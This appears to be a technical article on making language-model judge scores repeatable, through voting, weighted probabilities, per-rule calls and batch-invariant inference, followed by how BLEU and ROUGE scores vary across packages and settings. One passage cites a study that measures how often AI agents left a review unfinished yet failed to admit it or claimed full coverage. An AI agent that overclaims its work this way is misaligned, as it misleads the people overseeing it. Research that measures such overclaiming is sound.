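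Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, found more reassuring results when they ran five kinds of finance and accounting task 50 times each on older OpenAI models. The variation mostly did not change the conclusions of later statistical analyses, and combining three to five runs made the outputs more consistent. These results are compatible with Kim's if Kim's cases were closer to the threshold for statistical significance, where a small change in a coefficient is enough to change the conclusion.

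Switching models can have a larger effect here too. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compares three leading models that used the same instructions to rate how exposed different work tasks are to AI. Their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. In a later analysis of individual workers, the estimated effect size varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on which model did the rating. At county level, switching models changed the estimate from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one.

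Since exact repetition is often impossible, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes counting a replication as successful if its labels and the later regression coefficients fall within margins set in advance. The labels don't have to be identical, since two trained people working from the same instructions wouldn't produce identical labels either.

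## How to make a judge's scores more repeatable

Methods for making a judge's scores more repeatable differ mainly in how much control over the model they need. Anyone can save a judge's responses, rerun it and rewrite its questions. Reading its probabilities requires a provider that returns them, and only a team that runs the model itself can fix the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

### Save every call

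Saving a judge's calls as they are made costs almost nothing and lets a team redo every analysis on the saved responses, even if the provider retires the model and the calls can't be repeated. It doesn't make the judge any steadier, though. OpenAI's API reference gave gpt-5.3-chat-latest a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 and gpt-5.1-chat-latest one of 23 July. Names like these also point to whatever version is current, so a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is safer for a judge.

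The record of each judge call should contain the exact prompt as sent, the settings, the time, the returned model name and fingerprint, the token counts and the whole response. A team will need the whole response to correct the score if it later finds that its software extracted the wrong number.

Researchers can also use an archive to answer questions they hadn't thought of when they ran the calls. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models that interpret legal documents, had twelve saved responses to each prompt. To test whether voting would have helped, the researchers computed the result of a vote for every possible set of three responses, without calling a model again. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) published the data from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* with an interactive viewer, so readers can open a single case and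 see what the judge wrote.

An archive preserves old scores but can't score a new system. It also lacks any reasoning text that the provider kept back.

### Repeat and vote

Suppose a judge has two possible verdicts on an item and returns the less common one with probability q, which is the item's flip rate. If the runs are independent, a majority of three goes the wrong way when exactly two runs return the less common verdict, with probability 3q²(1 − q), or when all three do, with probability q³. Together these give

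error of a majority of three = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

"Error" here means missing the verdict that the judge itself gives most often. Longer votes follow the same logic with more terms.

| Flip rate of the item | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | 13.6% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

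The first row uses the average flip rate that Yagubyan measured, which makes voting look better than it is. An average of 0.136 could come from a set where a third of the questions have a flip rate of 0.4 and the rest have 0.004. A majority of three votes would then be wrong on about 12% of questions, not 5%, because almost all the errors fall on the questions with a flip rate of 0.4, where voting hardly helps. In Yagubyan's simulation, three votes missed the usual verdict about 10% of the time, which is closer to 12% than to 5%.

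Taking more votes is a poor way to settle a near tie. Reducing the majority vote's error to 5% takes about 65 votes at a flip rate of 0.4 and about 270 at 0.45. The result would also mean little, because a judge that picks one answer 55% of the time barely favors it.

It is better to report such an item as a tie, under a rule chosen before the votes come in. One such rule runs the judge 11 times and declares a winner only if at least nine votes agree. At a flip rate of 0.05, it finds the right winner 98% of the time. At 0.4 it declares a tie 88% of the time and picks the wrong winner in only 0.6% of cases, compared with 25% for a simple majority. (A true coin toss still produces a "winner" about 6.5% of the time.)

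The formula applies only to independent runs, and runs at temperature zero aren't independent because greedy decoding doesn't sample at random. Eleven such runs sent together may provide little more information than one, and so may 11 runs with the same seed. Votes should come from runs at a temperature above zero with a different seed each time, or at the default setting on models that no longer accept a temperature.

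A strong recent model may not need repeated votes when the question is clear. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether an AI agent that had left a review unfinished admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each of 774 cases with byte-identical input. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In most of the other cases, the verdicts were split between failing to mention the gap and claiming full coverage. Resampling one verdict per case changed each main result by less than a percentage point, so using eight verdicts instead of one would have made very little difference.

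Steadier verdicts aren't always more accurate. Voting worked better than turning off sampling for Haldar and Hockenmaier's older judges, but extra votes may add little after the first few. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on whether long research reports and records of coding sessions met specific criteria. In a test with six judges, accuracy rose over the first three to five votes and then barely changed. The gains were larger for coding sessions, where single verdicts were less stable.

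*Same Scores, Different Decisions* found almost no gain in accuracy from majority voting. On 30 questions, taking the majority of three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Voting over three calls with different prompts did slightly better on those questions, by 0.19 to 1.11 points, but made two of the models worse on 93 other questions.

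The same formula explains why voting can hurt. If a judge gets an item right in only 40% of its runs, a majority of three gets it right 35% of the time, so voting makes the judge repeat its usual mistake more consistently. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) adds that voting can improve little when calls on the same item are highly correlated. Whether to vote should therefore be decided with a pilot. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used a set of measurement calls to choose between one call and voting, and the chosen method did better than the alternative on 120 new items.

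### Average over the score's probabilities

A judge that outputs only a number has already computed a probability for every possible score, and a vote estimates those probabilities one draw at a time. Liu and colleagues used the probabilities directly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the final score is

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

They had two reasons besides stability. One digit often dominates a judge's scores, and whole numbers produce many ties between texts that differ slightly.

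Suppose that for output B, the correct reply about the refund, the API returns a probability of 0.50 for "4", 0.45 for "3" and 0.02 for "5". The remaining 0.03 went to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. Dividing by 0.97 makes the three scores' probabilities add up to 1, at 0.515, 0.464 and 0.021, and the weighted score is 3.56. If the next request is processed in a different batch and the probabilities of "4" and "3" swap, the score under greedy decoding drops from 4 to 3, while the weighted score drops only from 3.56 to 3.51.

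Averaging repeated runs could match this precision, but slowly. With these probabilities, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.12, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 115 runs.

The weighting also seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. On news summaries, GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.514 with weighting and 0.502 without, and GPT-3.5's was 0.401 with weighting and 0.346 without. A second rank measure, Kendall's tau, was higher for GPT-4 without weighting. Liu and colleagues argue that this result is misleading because the unweighted scores contain so many ties.

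The first practical difficulty is finding the token that contains the score. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) limited responses to five tokens, and in one example the score was the fourth. Its software found the first valid score in the response, took the probabilities of the alternatives at that position, gave zero to any score that the API didn't list, and rescaled the rest. Longer answers contain other digits, as in "Step 2", so the software in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) searched for the label "Score:" and took the first digit after it. This worked for at least 95% of the outputs of two of the paper's judges. When the label was missing, the software looked for the word "score" or "rating", and failing that took the last valid digit.

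Many teams force a judge to answer in a fixed format, using software that rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The reported probabilities therefore differ from the model's original ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) instead runs the finished answer through the model a second time with no format restriction and reads the probabilities from that pass. This is easy with an open-weight model, but with a hosted one it depends on the provider.

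If the judge writes an explanation before the score, the probabilities at the score token belong to that explanation only. *G-VEval* (2024) writes the full probability of a score as a sum over all possible explanations:

p(score) = p(score | R₁) × p(R₁) + p(score | R₂) × p(R₂) + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the explanations the judge might write. Using one explanation is a good approximation only if the weighted score hardly changes from one explanation to the next, which was the case in that study's tests of GPT-4o on captions. Otherwise a team would have to average several runs to get a stable number, and most of the saving would be gone.

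The larger obstacle is that fewer and fewer hosted models return the probabilities. OpenAI provides them only when reasoning is off, which excludes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol altogether. Users on OpenAI's developer forum say in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that OpenAI's reasoning models haven't returned them since o1-preview.

Even with reasoning off, support for token probabilities has been inconsistent. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that GPT-5.1 returned the probabilities of several alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 then worked with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A team should test its own model before relying on these probabilities. The probability of the chosen token alone isn't enough for a weighted score,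 but it still reveals a near tie, such as a "4" with a probability of 0.52.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position through Vertex AI, according to *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*. A team that runs an open-weight model can read every candidate token.

### Ask yes/no questions, one at a time

The prompt "Rate this reply from 1 to 5" doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, and near ties between scores tend to occur at these undefined boundaries. A checklist replaces the boundaries with specific questions. Output B would pass the questions about the refund's approval and date without using the word "refund", if the first question accepts other wording.

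The questions have to be answerable. When Peng and colleagues collected criteria for their benchmark, they removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some were matters of taste, some combined several conditions, and some depended on missing information, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" facts with no date given. Two independent groups of people agreed on 90.4% of the labels for the remaining criteria, so even well-written questions leave some disagreement.

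The wording of the instructions also has to stay fixed. Peng and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. On coding sessions, it raised the accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* treats stability over repeated calls and stability over reworded prompts as separate properties, and finds that a judge can gain one while losing the other. Getting the same score from ten runs of one prompt therefore doesn't show that the score would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

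Putting the whole checklist into one call is cheaper, but it can change the answers. Liao and colleagues at Princeton tested this in November 2026 with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether 500 conversations broke the rules, both with all the rules in one call and with one rule per call. The researchers repeated every call five times at temperature 1.

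A parent asked an AI whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI answered that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, and nearly all of those rates were lower. The judges' overall verdicts followed from their answers on the individual rules in the same call, so the judges were answering the individual questions more leniently rather than combining the answers incorrectly.

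Liao and colleagues counted a judge as inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on all the rules together differed from the verdict implied by its separate answers on each rule. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise is probably arithmetic, since a single "yes" among the separate answers makes the implied verdict a violation. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations for each rule, independently, it would wrongly flag 4% of them with two rules and 68% with 57. The study has no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show that the separate verdicts are better. It does show that the two procedures aren't interchangeable, and a team that adds a question to its checklist may change the answers to the existing questions.

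Peng and colleagues checked judges against correct answers, and their results support using a separate call for each criterion when the material is long. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, putting several criteria in one call had small, mixed effects. On coding sessions averaging 49,400 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

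Requiring a judge to write a verdict on every rule before the overall one doesn't reliably make its scores more repeatable. When Liao and colleagues tried this, inconsistency fell for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and rose for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. After they trained Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, to match its own separate answers, its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules also helped, without changing the judge. The two best rewrites both added rules about which rules take priority, and they made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent while making 4% inconsistent.

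For most checklists, the simple remedy is to ask one question per call. Ten questions then take ten calls, each of which includes the text again, although prefix caching can reduce the cost if the text comes before the question.

### Run the judge on batch-invariant software

A team that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same judge indefinitely, because no provider can update or retire its copy. The team can also use batch-invariant software to remove the variation in scores that changes in batching cause at temperature zero.

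Thinking Machines built its version by rewriting the GPU routines, called kernels, that compute long sums. For matrix multiplication, it compiled one configuration and used it for every input shape, even when another would have been faster. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, was harder because its sums grow with the text and the software has to split them among cores.

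Software usually splits a sum over earlier tokens into a fixed number of pieces. Splitting 1,000 tokens four ways gives pieces of 250, and the boundaries move whenever the number of tokens or pieces changes. Thinking Machines kept the size of the pieces constant instead, so 1,000 tokens make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. It also made the software merge cached and new tokens before the calculation starts, which removes the differences that prefix caching causes.

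Deterministic inference is slower. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with vLLM's defaults, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for its deterministic version in SGLang, with most tests between 25% and 45%. Over 50 trials per prompt, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. For a judge that marks a few hundred texts, the delay is minutes at most, but a company that serves customers from the same machines would notice it much more.

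*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for that second case. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed in ordinary mixed batches, then runs them through the model again in a fixed-size pass, padded with dummy tokens if necessary. The kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so this second pass always gives the same result. If the two passes match, the server releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps everything before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking is fast because the model can process existing tokens all at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

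In one test of LLM-42, more than half of the requests needed no correction, and in the main throughput tests the server never had to redo more than 11% of the tokens. The bigger advantage is that users can turn on repeatability for individual requests. When 11 requests shared a server and only one needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, cutting throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 kept it at 911. A judge could therefore share a server with a chatbot without slowing it much. However, the tests used only one model, the small Llama 3.1 8B.

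Running the model in FP32 is a cruder option that needs no new kernels. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found no changed tokens in 32,640 steps with FP32, but it took roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues still saw a few answers diverge in FP32 when they also changed the hardware.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main experiment tried to change the model instead of the arithmetic. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the logits of the two likeliest tokens were too close:

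penalty = max(0, m − gap)

With m set to 1.5, a gap of 2 between the leading token and its rival incurs no penalty, and a gap of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 1. The value of m is twice a near-worst-case numerical disturbance, since the disturbance might lower the leading token's value and raise its rival's by the same amount. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% and the share of divergent answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, depending on m.

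The method makes close calls rarer but does not make the remaining ones safer, since the typical gap at which a token still changed was 0.125 both before and after. The benefit also disappeared on text unlike the training data, and the researchers trained only models with fewer than half a billion parameters, far smaller than any model suitable as a judge. Because the penalty rewards a wide gap whichever token is correct, it could also turn a judge's real near tie into a confident verdict, and the team would lose its best sign that the item should count as a tie.

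The batch-invariant kernels are the practical choice for now, and both main open-source serving programs include them. vLLM's version is still in beta. It runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers list the models they have checked, including DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It also replaces the atomic adds that vLLM otherwise uses for LoRA adapters. A single flag turns on SGLang's version, which uses a seed of 42 unless the user sets another, so 11 votes at a temperature of 1 would all be identical.

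Limiting the judge to models that vLLM's developers have checked lowers accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B is one of the largest of these models. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, where guessing scores 50, it scored 77.1 on coding sessions, compared with 89.4 for GPT-5.4. The gap was smaller on research reports, where it scored 88.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7. Kimi K2.6 did better than GPT-OSS-120B on both but isn't on vLLM's list.

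A team should also test vLLM's batch-invariant mode on its own hardware before relying on it. Yang, In and Zhang (*Batch-invariance*, 2025) tested the first version and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes one of vLLM's own tests that sometimes failed on Nvidia's L4 GPUs with the mode on but passed on other hardware. The number of GPUs should also stay the same, because batch-invariant kernels don't remove the differences caused by splitting a model over a different number of GPUs, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

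A team can check whether batching changes its judge's responses by scoring a set of saved texts alone, then again alongside unrelated requests, and comparing the responses character by character. The texts should vary in length because batching can affect some lengths and not others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that ordinary software on one GPU happened to give the same results for 512-token inputs at every batch size they tried. With 384-token inputs and a batch size of 8, more than half of the gaps between the top two tokens changed.

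## How BLEU and ROUGE are computed, and how their scores go wrong

BLEU and ROUGE only count words, so they can give identical scores on any laptop, while a language-model judge needs special software and unchanging hardware to repeat its scores exactly. But two papers can report different BLEU or ROUGE scores for the same outputs, because each name covers several formulas and software packages, and some of the packages are faulty.

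### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced the metric for machine translation in a paper also called *BLEU*. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so "the refund" is a 2-gram. For each length from one to four, the precision is

pₙ = (n-grams in the output that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the output)

BLEU clips matches, so an n-gram can match no more often than it occurs in the reference. In the refund example, output B ("on 3 May the company agreed to pay the money back") contains "the" twice, but the reference ("the refund was approved on 3 May") contains it once, so only one counts as a match. Without clipping, a system could get a perfect p₁ by writing "the the the".

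| Length n | Output A (wrong) | Output B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 4/11 |
| 2 | 5/7 | 2/10 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0/8 |

The extra "not" removes one of output A's eight possible single-word matches but four of its five possible four-word matches, because every four-word sequence except "approved on 3 May" includes it.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since "the refund" matches perfectly as far as it goes. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r and exp(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter. The full formula takes the geometric mean of the four precisions:

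BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Output A is longer than the reference, so BP is 1. Its precisions multiply to 1/16, and the fourth root of that is 0.50. Output B scores 0 because a single precision of zero makes the product zero. Many packages avoid this with smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number. With the default smoothing in sacreBLEU, a widely used package, output B scores about 0.15.

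### ROUGE

Lin (2004) designed ROUGE for summaries, where the main worry is that the system leaves something out. ROUGE-N was therefore originally a recall score, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. Papers now usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts. Output A has 7 matching words, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 7/(8 + 7) = 0.93. Output B has 4, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 4/(11 + 7) = 0.44. ROUGE-2 uses the same formula on pairs of neighbouring words, giving 2 × 5/(7 + 6) = 0.77 for A and 2 × 2/(10 + 6) = 0.25 for B.

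ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Output A contains the whole reference if you skip "not", so its ROUGE-L is 0.93. For output B, the longest common subsequence is "on 3 May", so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 3/(11 + 7) = 0.33.

Two more replies show what the formulas reward.

| Reply | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
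|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the refund was not approved on 3 May | No | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| the refund was approved on 4 May | No | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| the refund was approved | Yes | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| B: on 3 May the company agreed to pay the money back | Yes | 0 or 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Both false replies score higher than both true ones on BLEU, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The short true reply has perfect precision at every n-gram length, but the brevity penalty cuts its BLEU score by more than half. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) lists wrong names and numbers among the errors that automatic metrics can't detect, and the reply with the wrong date contains such an error. These four replies are invented, so they can't show how often this happens on real outputs. Finding that out requires comparing metric scores with human ratings.

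### Why the arithmetic repeats exactly

In sacreBLEU, *bleu.py* counts the matches and n-grams in each sentence, adds up the counts over the test set and applies the formula once to the totals. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, unlike the rounded numbers inside a language model, so the way the computer divides the work doesn't affect the totals. The final logarithms and exponential involve rounding, but they start from the same totals every time, and any difference between machines would be far too small to show in a published score.

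Nothing in the calculation samples a token or depends on a server's other customers, and no provider can retire the formula.

The statistics computed around a score can reintroduce randomness. To estimate a confidence interval, sacreBLEU draws 1,000 random resamples of the test sentences, but it fixes the seed at 12345, so even the interval repeats unless the user changes the seed. By default, Hugging Face's version of ROUGE estimates the average over a test set by random resampling without a fixed seed, so the last decimals can change between runs. A user can avoid this by requesting the individual scores and averaging them.

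In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluation tool that includes BLEU, ROUGE and language-model judges. Its BLEU and ROUGE scores matched those from established packages to within 0.00001. Its judge metrics, which used GPT-4o mini, had standard deviations of up to 0.05 over five runs, which is good for a judge but thousands of times larger than the BLEU and ROUGE differences.

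### Settings that change the score

Post (2018) argued in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that BLEU "is not a single metric" because its value depends on settings that papers often leave out. The refund replies show how much a few of these settings can change a single sentence's score.

| Setting | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-casing | A, with a capital "The" | BLEU 0.50 if the software lower-cases the text, 0.41 if it doesn't |
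| Tokenization | A, with a full stop at the end | BLEU 0.43 if the software splits the full stop from "May", 0.35 if it doesn't |
| Smoothing | B | BLEU 0, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.22, depending on the method |
| Stemming | refunds approved on 3 May | ROUGE-1 0.83 with stemming, 0.67 without |

Tokenization means splitting the text into words before counting them. A package that splits only at spaces treats "May." and "May" as different words. Users often tokenized the reference in their own way before passing it to the scoring script, which Post identified as the main reason papers' scores weren't comparable.

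Post took one translation system's outputs for 12 language directions and computed BLEU after preparing the text in several common ways. In each direction, the highest and lowest scores differed by between 0.5 and 1.8 points, about 1.0 on average, on BLEU's usual scale from 0 to 100. The largest gap was in German to English, where the same translations scored 31.2 with a popular tokenizer and 33.0 with the official one. Ignoring capital letters raised the official tokenizer's score to 34.2, so the same translations could have published BLEU scores 3 points apart.

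For comparison, an example in the sacreBLEU documentation gives one English-to-German system a score of 26.6, with a 95% interval of ±0.6 from the choice of test sentences. Changing the tokenizer can therefore shift a score as much as drawing a new sample of sentences, or more. Post noted that such differences are often larger than the improvement a paper reports.

The problem is worse for languages written without spaces. In another of the documentation's examples, Japanese translations score 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. The software picks the right tokenizer automatically only if the user specifies the language.

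Some ways of preparing the text also inflate scores. Older translation systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced rare words with a placeholder. If a researcher mistakenly does the same to the reference, every placeholder in the output can match one in the reference. Post simulated this, and one English-to-Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. An early version of his own scoring process had a milder form of this mistake, in which changes to the reference moved scores by half a point.

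#### Smoothing and averaging

Smoothing matters mostly for single sentences, because a whole test set almost always contains at least one match of every length. In sacreBLEU's default method, the first precision with no matches becomes 1 divided by twice the number of n-grams, and the next becomes 1 divided by four times the number. Output B has no matches among its eight 4-grams, so p₄ becomes 1/16. The "floor" option counts 0.1 of a match instead, which gives output B a score of 0.10. The "add-k" option adds 1 to the matches and the totals at every length above one. That raises output B's score to 0.22 and output A's from 0.50 to 0.59, even though output A already had matches at every length.

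BLEU implementations with similar names can have different defaults. TorchMetrics' *Sacre BLEU Score* function follows sacreBLEU but, according to its documentation, leaves smoothing off by default. Output B would therefore score 0 in TorchMetrics and 0.15 in sacreBLEU.

BLEU can also go wrong on very short texts. A perfect reply of "3 May" has no 3-grams or 4-grams, so sacreBLEU scores it 0 by default. With the effective order setting, the calculation stops at the longest n-gram the reply can contain, and the same reply scores 100. sacreBLEU prints a warning recommending this setting when someone scores single sentences without it. Someone who evaluates a chatbot's one-line answers with the defaults could easily miss the warning and conclude that the bot fails every short question.

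A test set's BLEU score also depends on how the sentences are combined. Papineni and colleagues defined BLEU to pool the counts from all the sentences and apply the formula once, but some people compute a score for each sentence and average those. If outputs A and B were a two-sentence test set, pooling would give 0.26, while averaging would give 0.25 without smoothing and 0.32 with sacreBLEU's default smoothing. ROUGE scores are usually averages over texts.

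#### Stemming and recall

Stemming cuts words to a common root, so that "refunds" matches "refund". While rebuilding some earlier systems for *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating the text around scientific citations, researchers switched from Hugging Face's ROUGE to files2rouge, the package a previous paper had used, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points. Files2rouge stems words by default and Hugging Face's version doesn't. Tokenization and the removal of common words such as "the" also affected the scores.

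Papers also differ in whether they report recall or F1. Output A has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.93, and output B has 0.57 and 0.44. Adding text to a summary can't lower its recall, so recall makes sense only if all the summaries have about the same length. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that the usual choice of F1 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had no empirical basis. From 2005, the Document Understanding Conferences, which hosted much of the early testing of summarizers, used recall for ROUGE-2 and another variant. The survey also found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and that 69% used nothing else.

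#### The references

Suppose a second person writes another reference for the refund reply, "on 3 May the company agreed to refund the money". BLEU counts a match with either reference. Output A stays at 0.50, while output B rises from 0.15 to 0.63, so B now correctly ranks above A.

The effect is smaller but still clear on a real test set. Post scored one English-to-Finnish system at 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. Some Arabic and Chinese test sets came with four references, which pushed scores into the high 40s and gave people the impression that systems translated those languages unusually well.

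When there are several references, a ROUGE user can report either the highest score or the mean. For output B and the two refund references, the highest ROUGE-1 is 0.86 and the mean is 0.65.

One test set name can refer to different sets of sentences. The English-to-German set from the 2014 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, because the organizers removed some faulty sentences for the competition and later restored corrected ones. Post found that many researchers didn't know there were two.

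### Packages that disagree

Lin's original ROUGE software is a Perl script that is awkward to use, so other people wrote their own versions, which don't all give the same scores.

*Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018) describes a team's work for a biomedical question-answering competition. The organizers scored entries with the Perl script's ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words and pairs of words with up to four others between them. The Python library that the team used for its reinforcement learning experiments didn't offer SU4. On 5,000 randomly chosen snippets, the library also gave lower ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores than the Perl script. The mean of those two Python scores was the best available substitute for SU4, but it tracked SU4 only noisily, so the team was optimizing its system for a somewhat different score from the one the organizers would use.

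Ganesan (2018) released a Java version, *ROUGE 2.0*, and checked it against the Perl script. For n-grams longer than one word, the Perl script seemed to add 1 to every count, which isn't in Lin's formula. Ganesan couldn't tell whether this was deliberate smoothing and left it out. If the extra 1 applies to the matches and to both totals, it would raise ROUGE-2 from 0.77 to 0.80 for output A and from 0.25 to 0.33 for output B. It would affect the scores of short texts much more than those of long ones.

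ROUGE-L scores can depend on whether the software detects sentence breaks. For summaries of several sentences, Lin's method compares each reference sentence with each output sentence separately. Suppose the reference is "the refund was approved on 3 May" followed by "the money will arrive on Friday", and the output contains the same two sentences in the opposite order. Compared sentence by sentence, everything matches and ROUGE-L is 1.00. If the software treats each text as one long string, the longest common subsequence is only the refund sentence, and ROUGE-L is 0.54. Some packages find sentences by looking for line breaks, so a user who strips the line breaks while tidying the text gets the lower score without warning.

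*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023), a systematic review of more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE, measured how common these problems were. Most of the publications omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. Thousands of papers had used nonstandard packages with bugs that produced incorrect scores. Because authors seldom cite their software, Grusky found it nearly impossible to tell which scores were correct. The faulty packages included rouge-score, the Python package that much current work relies on, and Ganesan's ROUGE 2.0.

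Lucas and colleagues ran 267 validation cases in 2026, and all their overlap metrics passed, but they checked ROUGE against rouge-score. Their ROUGE result therefore shows that the two packages agree, and if rouge-score still has a defect, their tool has it too.

Reproduced scores can also differ from published ones because rerunning a model generates new summaries, which may not match the originals. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) tried to reproduce the published ROUGE scores of several summarization models. Most came out about the same or slightly higher, but a few were off by around 3 points, with the largest gaps for a model called PRIMERA. Stemming alone made a 3-point difference in *CiteBench*, so different scoring settings could also explain gaps of this size. We can't tell which explanation is right without the original summaries.

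### Publishing a score that others can check

For BLEU, the simplest remedy is to use one package for the whole computation. Post wrote sacreBLEU to do this. It downloads the standard test sets itself, so the user never handles the reference, and it applies the tokenization that WMT uses. The user supplies the system's output as untokenized text. Each score comes with a signature, a short string that records the settings. An example in the sacreBLEU documentation begins `BLEU|nrefs:1|case:mixed`, which means that the score used one reference and was case-sensitive. The rest of the string records that effective order was off, that the software used the standard WMT tokenizer and the default smoothing, and that the package was version 2.0.0. The documentation strongly recommends printing the signature in the paper. Without such a record, Post couldn't determine with certainty the settings behind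 four of seven influential translation papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

The 2018 version of the sacreBLEU signature named the test set, but the newer one doesn't, so a paper has to name the test set separately, along with the subset or release if there is more than one. If a team uses its own references, "nrefs:1" records only how many there were, not their text.

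ROUGE users have to describe their settings by hand. A usable description includes the package and its version, whether stemming was on, whether the figures are recall or F1, and how the software found sentence breaks and combined multiple references. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* is a fair model for most of this. It names the library, reports using the default settings except with stemming on, and describes how the whitespace was cleaned up beforehand.

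Publishing the outputs and references is more useful than any description of the scoring, because another team can then rescore them with a package it trusts. Readers can also correct a paper's scores years later if a package turns out to have a bug, which they can't do for most of the papers in Grusky's review.

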